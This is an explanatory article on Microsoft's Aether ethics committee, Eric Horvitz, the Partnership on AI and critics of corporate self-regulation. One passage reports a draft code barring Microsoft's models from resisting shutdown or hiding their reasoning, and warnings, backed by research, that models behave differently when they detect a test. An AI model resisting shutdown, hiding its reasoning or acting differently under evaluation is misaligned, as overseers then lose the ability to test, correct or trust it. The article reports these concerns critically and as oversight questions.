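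A valid seal shows where a video came from and whether anyone has altered it, but a genuine video can still mislead people about what happened. A missing seal proves very little, since most genuine pictures don't have one and people can remove it from those that do. Microsoft now combines the signed records with watermarks, which are signals hidden in the image or sound.

Outsiders can check this more easily than anything else Horvitz credits to Aether, because the standard is public and other companies use it. It was also fairly easy for Microsoft to support, since it didn't require turning away a customer or delaying a product.

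### Aether in 2026

Microsoft's 2026 transparency report doesn't mention Aether or Horvitz, though it covers responsible AI in detail over nearly 70 pages, including who oversees the work. A Responsible AI Council, led by Brad Smith and Kevin Scott, meets every quarter and includes senior executives from all parts of the business. Below the council, managers and "champions" in the product groups help teams apply the Standard. Microsoft's responsible AI leaders also report regularly to a committee of the board of directors. The report also covers C2PA, but not the Aether team that helped start it.

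The omission doesn't prove that Aether has closed or lost its influence. As far as outsiders can tell, Horvitz was still its chair in February 2026, and a report for customers and regulators may leave out an advisory committee. But the report covers university partnerships and a council of teenagers, so Microsoft evidently didn't think readers needed to know about Aether.

A more telling sign is that the Office of Responsible AI now does work very similar to Aether's remaining job. In 2025 it started an Emerging Technologies program, which examines new capabilities such as AI memory and gives product teams early guidance on risks that formal policy may not cover yet. Laser studies have a similar purpose. Aether and the office may work together on this, since Horvitz describes close cooperation between them. The office may also be gradually replacing Aether, as it did with the Sensitive Uses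 review.

Microsoft's newest rules come from another part of the company, Microsoft AI, the division that develops its own models. On September 14, 2026, the division published a draft code of conduct for those models. The 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the division, described the draft as a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The division asked for the public's views in *Humanist AI in practice* (Microsoft AI, 2026). It is unclear whether Aether had any part in the draft.

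The code addresses some of Horvitz's concerns. It bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. Three months earlier, Horvitz and West had warned that people were losing the ability to follow how AI systems work. A ban on hidden reasoning would help if the models obeyed it, but it will be hard to check whether they do. Horvitz and West also warned about models that behave differently when they detect a test, and Microsoft's 2026 report describes research that supports this warning.

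## Whether companies can restrain themselves: Horvitz and the critics

Horvitz supports governing AI through more than company committees like Aether. In his 2022 lecture, he showed a chart of four kinds of governance: self-regulation by companies that share what they learn, standards from professional bodies such as the IEEE, federal and state law, and understandings or treaties between countries. He argued that AI was moving fast enough to need all of them.

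Microsoft can change an internal rule in a week, while Congress may take years to pass a law. But Microsoft can drop the rule just as quickly, and its competitors don't have to follow it. Company rules therefore work best as a stopgap until legislation passes. Horvitz's critics think companies use them to prevent that legislation.

### The Partnership on AI

Horvitz's main attempt at cooperation between companies was the Partnership on AI. Microsoft, Google and its lab DeepMind, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded it in September 2016, the year Horvitz and Brad Smith agreed on Aether. Horvitz was a founding chair, and he still chaired the board when he announced a change of executive director in the partnership's *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair* (2020).

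The founders began with eight tenets, one of which committed members to oppose uses of AI that would violate human rights. Horvitz told Xconomy, in *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* (2016), that he felt "extremely empowered" to make decisions for Microsoft during the drafting. He sensed that lawyers at some other companies were checking what the words might mean for business, but he didn't think anybody felt the final text was a compromise. If competing companies could agree to the tenets that comfortably, they probably didn't have to give up much of what they were planning.

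Horvitz also wanted the Partnership to fund research on finding biased data and on making AI systems explainable. The group would not lobby, but he thought its research might show regulators where AI needed rules.

By October 2020 the Partnership had more than 100 members, over half of them nonprofits, civic groups or human rights groups, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020). It had published a guide to facial recognition for policymakers, called for special visas for AI researchers, and overseen a deepfake detection contest. (Microsoft took part in the contest, although an Aether team had concluded in 2019 that detection would fail.) None of this work, though useful, required members to stop selling any product.

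Nonprofits made up a smaller share of the Partnership on AI's board than of its membership. Its website listed 13 board members in about 2021, seven of whom worked for Google, DeepMind, Facebook, Apple, Amazon, IBM or Microsoft. The others included people from the American Civil Liberties Union, Harvard and the MacArthur Foundation.

Rodrigo Ochigame attacked the Partnership in The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), having been a student researcher at one of its members, the MIT Media Lab. Ochigame argues that technology companies can accept having no law, or a law that requires technical adjustments, but not a law that bans a profitable product. In Ochigame's view, talk of ethics and fairness helps companies by turning the debate toward adjustments. In 2019 San Francisco and three other cities passed strict bans on facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington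 state for a milder law that would require tests for bias but let companies that passed keep selling the technology. Critics call this use of ethics as public relations "ethics washing".

Ochigame's main example from inside the Partnership is a California bill that expanded the use of software to score the risk of releasing defendants before trial. Ochigame and several colleagues opposed such software altogether because it learns from arrest records, which depend on where the police make arrests as well as on who commits crimes, and no technical adjustment fixes that. The Partnership's draft statement instead set out minimum requirements for using the software responsibly. After the group objected, the staff added that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone, without a hearing. VentureBeat later described the Partnership as opposing these algorithms, which is a stronger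 position than the one in the sentence Ochigame quotes.

The subject was easy for the companies because none of the major ones sold the software. Several sold facial recognition, and the Partnership took no position on that.

According to Ochigame, Mustafa Suleyman discussed in a private meeting in January 2019 how the promotion of AI ethics had become a "whitewashing" effort, though he said the original intentions were nobler. Suleyman was then the Partnership's founding co-chair and is now the head of Microsoft AI. He did not respond to The Intercept's requests for comment.

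The digital rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI (PAI) in October 2020, after about a year as a member. It wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and it saw no prospect of PAI agreeing. More broadly, it said it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies".

Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, answered that it had been running programs for only two years and that changing an industry takes time. She told VentureBeat that its work on fairness and transparency had already influenced some companies, but she declined to name them. Her point about time is fair, but without names, outsiders could not check the influence she described.

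It is harder to show that the Partnership delayed any law. Cities banned facial recognition while the Partnership stayed neutral, and the ACLU, one of its members, campaigned for such bans. At most, the Partnership may have made the companies look more responsible than they were, which could matter to an undecided legislator.

### What Horvitz has said about laws and pauses

Horvitz has also advised the US government. He chaired the work on ethical and trustworthy AI at the National Security Commission on AI, according to Microsoft. He helped lead studies on healthcare and the biosciences as a member of the president's science council, according to the National Academy of Medicine. He has also testified to a Senate subcommittee about AI in military cyber operations.

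These are sensible uses of his expertise, but his employer also sells to the government. In 2019, while he was on the commission, the Pentagon awarded Microsoft a $10 billion cloud-computing contract. There is no sign that the contract affected his advice, but it shows why critics want some advisers who don't work for a supplier.

Horvitz has publicly favored regulation in general, but he tends to be cautious about specific proposals to restrain AI companies. In March 2023, more than 20,000 people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months. In an interview with Mathews (2023), *Microsoft's chief scientific officer, one of the world's leading A.I. experts*, Horvitz said he respected the signers but called the request ill-defined and the pause too short to mean much. He wanted to "jump in, as opposed to pause", with faster research and more investment in understanding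 and regulating AI.

Horvitz was right that the request for a pause was vague. But faster research can replace a pause only if researchers learn about the risks faster than companies release new products, and Microsoft was then hurrying to release OpenAI's models.

In the same interview, Horvitz said he preferred to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies and laws, such as those against discrimination in jobs and housing. This works well for software that screens job applicants, but less well for a general model that could help someone design a pathogen, because the danger comes from what the model can do before anyone has chosen a use. A year later, he and his co-authors called for laws on the release of powerful systems, so he seems to have moved toward regulating the systems as well as their uses.

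Soon after the interview, Horvitz signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, as did Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Its signers agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Horvitz's signature is a little surprising, since he had just told Mathews that he was "least concerned" about AI taking over. He may have been thinking of engineered pathogens, or thought that even a very small risk of extinction deserved attention. Signing also did not commit Microsoft to anything, whereas a pause would have delayed its products.

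At a meeting of the AAAI, Horvitz asked scientists to tell governments that guidance and controls can make the field advance faster. He was talking about regulation in general, and said, "It can speed us up done properly." In June 2025, *The Guardian* reported that he had said President Trump's proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws would "hold us back", which became the best-known remark on regulation attributed to him. The paper corrected the article on June 24 and gave it a new headline, *Regulation 'done properly' can help with AI progress, says Microsoft chief scientist*. The corrected article has no statement from him for or against the ban.

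The Financial Times had reported that Microsoft was lobbying for the ban. Fred Humphries, who runs the company's US government affairs, described a more specific position to The Guardian. He said Microsoft supported "federal preemption" on the safety and security of frontier models, meaning that federal law would override state law, but that states should keep room to act in areas they traditionally govern. Companies have a real interest in not facing 50 sets of rules, but preemption reduces regulation if Congress overrides the state laws without passing a strong law of its own.

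The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, argues that the largest technology companies want looser laws as well as clearer ones. It attributes the ban's failure in the Senate to how the sponsors had to draft it for a budget bill, rather than to nearly unanimous opposition to the idea. Horvitz's general case for regulation was therefore compatible with Microsoft's lobbying, and it gave legislators little help in deciding how to vote.

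In February 2026, a Stanford student asked Horvitz about the most important open questions in assessing safety. He answered that AI companies will at some point "become like electric power companies", according to The Stanford Daily, which took him to mean that they can't guarantee safety in every use of their models. That is true and a good reason to regulate the businesses that use AI, but it also moves some of the responsibility away from companies like Microsoft. The comparison is weaker for a model that can act by itself, because electricity can't choose what to do.

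Several leading AI companies pledged in September 2026 to slow development of their most advanced models after a series of security incidents. Microsoft AI released its draft code of conduct at the same time. "There's no flat stop here. We have to keep developing," Suleyman said in Claims Journal's *Microsoft Joins AI Firms Calling for Caution With Cutting-Edge Models* (2026), adding that this required a bit more caution. The coverage doesn't quote Horvitz, so it is unclear from it whether he supports a slowdown. His editorial with West that June was about keeping AI understandable, which someone could want whether or not they supported a slowdown.

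### How much depends on Microsoft's leaders

Critics have a simpler objection to Aether itself, which is that its power depends on the people it advises. Microsoft says in a training course that its Senior Leadership Team makes the final decision on the most sensitive, novel and significant AI matters. Those executives are also responsible for the company's profits.

The main outside study of Aether partly supports this objection. Jessica Cussins Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, published it in 2020, and VentureBeat's *How Microsoft, OpenAI, and OECD are putting AI ethics principles into practice* describes its findings. Aether had seven working groups at the time. It helped write Microsoft's policy on contracts with the Department of Defense and helped decide policy on facial recognition in a federal prison. A purely decorative committee would not get matters this consequential.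 But Newman concluded that ethics work needs leadership from the top, so the same arrangement could become weak under different leaders. Her study is also only partly independent, because she relied in part on interviews with people in charge, including Horvitz.

Microsoft answers the complaint about secrecy by claiming, in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up*, "a strong track record of publicly reporting on its human rights commitments". It does publish long reports, which include a few cases it has chosen. Horvitz goes further on access to models. He told Mathews that companies shouldn't keep their models "cloistered" and should share them with academic researchers, though he opposed releasing the raw models to everyone because the safety work wouldn't come with them. Researchers with access to a model could find its faults, but they still wouldn't know what Aether had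 advised or whether the executives had listened.

### Has internal review stopped profitable business?

Microsoft has probably restrained itself at least sometimes. Horvitz says that the company declined or limited some sales after reviews, and it would be odd for him to repeat this for years if it were false. But a company can turn down a small contract for the sake of its reputation without giving up much.

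In June 2020, Microsoft announced a larger restriction, a temporary halt to selling facial recognition to US police. Amazon did the same. Both announcements came during some of the largest protests in American history, so public pressure is at least as likely an explanation as internal review. VentureBeat doesn't connect Microsoft's decision to Aether.

The fate of Microsoft's ethics and society team is the best evidence of what happens when a lot of money is at stake. The team, which was separate from Aether and the Office of Responsible AI, helped designers apply Microsoft's principles to products. It had about 30 people in 2020. Microsoft cut it to about seven in October 2022 and eliminated it on March 6, 2023, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*.

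Platformer obtained a recording of the October meeting. John Montgomery, a vice president, told the team that the pressure from Scott and chief executive Satya Nadella to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly was "very very high". An employee asked him to reconsider, and he refused. Microsoft had a strong reason to hurry. It had told investors that each percentage point of the search market was worth $2 billion a year.

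The team had also written a memo about Bing Image Creator, a tool that makes pictures from text. In tests, typing an artist's name and a medium such as "painting" produced images that were almost impossible to tell from the artist's real work. The team proposed blocking the names of living artists. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking those names. Microsoft says it modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, but Platformer's account doesn't list the changes.

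Horvitz told Mathews that the coverage was "amplified and distorted". He described the laid-off employees as a small design team, "quite peripheral" to the main work on responsible AI, and estimated that more than 120 people had worked on the safety of Bing's chatbot and related products. A spokeswoman said that Microsoft had laid off fewer than ten people and that hundreds at the company worked on these issues.

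He is right that this wasn't the end of responsible AI at Microsoft, though some early headlines may have given that impression. But his answer is about the number of people working on it, and the more serious part of the story is the pressure to release models quickly. Scott now helps lead the company's Responsible AI Council. If he and Nadella wanted the models out quickly, 120 people could improve the products but would have found it hard to delay them. Platformer doesn't mention Aether, so its report on the layoffs doesn't show that anyone overruled the committee.

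Microsoft could settle most of this dispute by publishing each year how often reviewers recommended refusing or delaying a product, how often executives overruled them, and roughly how much revenue was involved. An outside auditor could check the figures without revealing customers' names. If executives nearly always accepted the reviewers' advice even when it cost Microsoft revenue, the critics would be wrong, at least so far, about Aether's dependence on executives.

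### Has it caught problems before outsiders did?

Aether's pre-release study of GitHub Copilot, which led to new safety features, is the best example on Microsoft's side.

Bing's chatbot is a less flattering case. A widely read New York Times article in early 2023 described its erratic behavior. Horvitz told Mathews that Microsoft had tested the system heavily, but that some early users kept a single conversation going for hours, in ways the company's testers hadn't fully tried. He regards a limited release as one of the best tests available, and a small group of testers will never think of everything millions of people might do. Still, outsiders found the problem in a product that was already public. Horvitz hasn't published the results of Aether's GPT-4 study, so outsiders can't tell whether the experts had warned about long conversations.

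The most serious failure concerned the Israeli military. In May 2025, after employees and the public raised concerns about the war in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) reported that it had reviewed the matter with the help of an outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees, read documents, and found no evidence that the military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people or had broken the company's terms of service.

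On August 6, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On September 25, Brad Smith told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story and had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services (Smith (2025), *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

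Smith thanked *The Guardian* and said its sources had information Microsoft couldn't get, because the company doesn't look at customers' content. That is a good reason for not knowing what was in the files, but it doesn't fully explain the first review's mistake. The second review didn't look at customers' content either. It used Microsoft's own financial records, internal documents and messages, which contained evidence about storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. The first reviewers could presumably have examined the same kinds of records, but they didn't have *The Guardian*'s reporting to guide their search.

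Neither statement mentions Aether, and it would be wrong to blame the committee for a contract it may never have seen. Much of the service was ordinary storage, which might not have counted as an AI application for a Sensitive Uses review. That would be a weakness in the review, since a surveillance program depends on storing recordings as much as on using AI to search them.

Microsoft gave up some paying business here, which suggests it was willing to forgo some profit. But it acted after the press report and kept its other work with Israel, including cybersecurity. In Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025), Deborah Brown called the decision an "important first step" and wanted a full review of Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli authorities.

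Microsoft had promised to publish its factual findings, but in May 2026 the digital rights group EFF, Access Now, Amnesty International and others were still asking it to. The next month the company announced that the inquiry was over and that it would strengthen the checks it makes before signing national security contracts, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). Checking before the sale is the right remedy because Microsoft has chosen not to look at what customers store afterward.

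Three cases are too few to measure how often internal review works, and they are not a fair sample. The public usually hears nothing when Aether catches a problem early, while a failure can end up in a newspaper. Microsoft could correct this by publishing Aether's Laser studies a year or two after each product comes out, when fewer commercial secrets are left to protect. Readers could then compare the dangers the experts listed with the ones that users and journalists found later. The GPT-4 study would be a good first choice because newer models overtook GPT-4 long ago.
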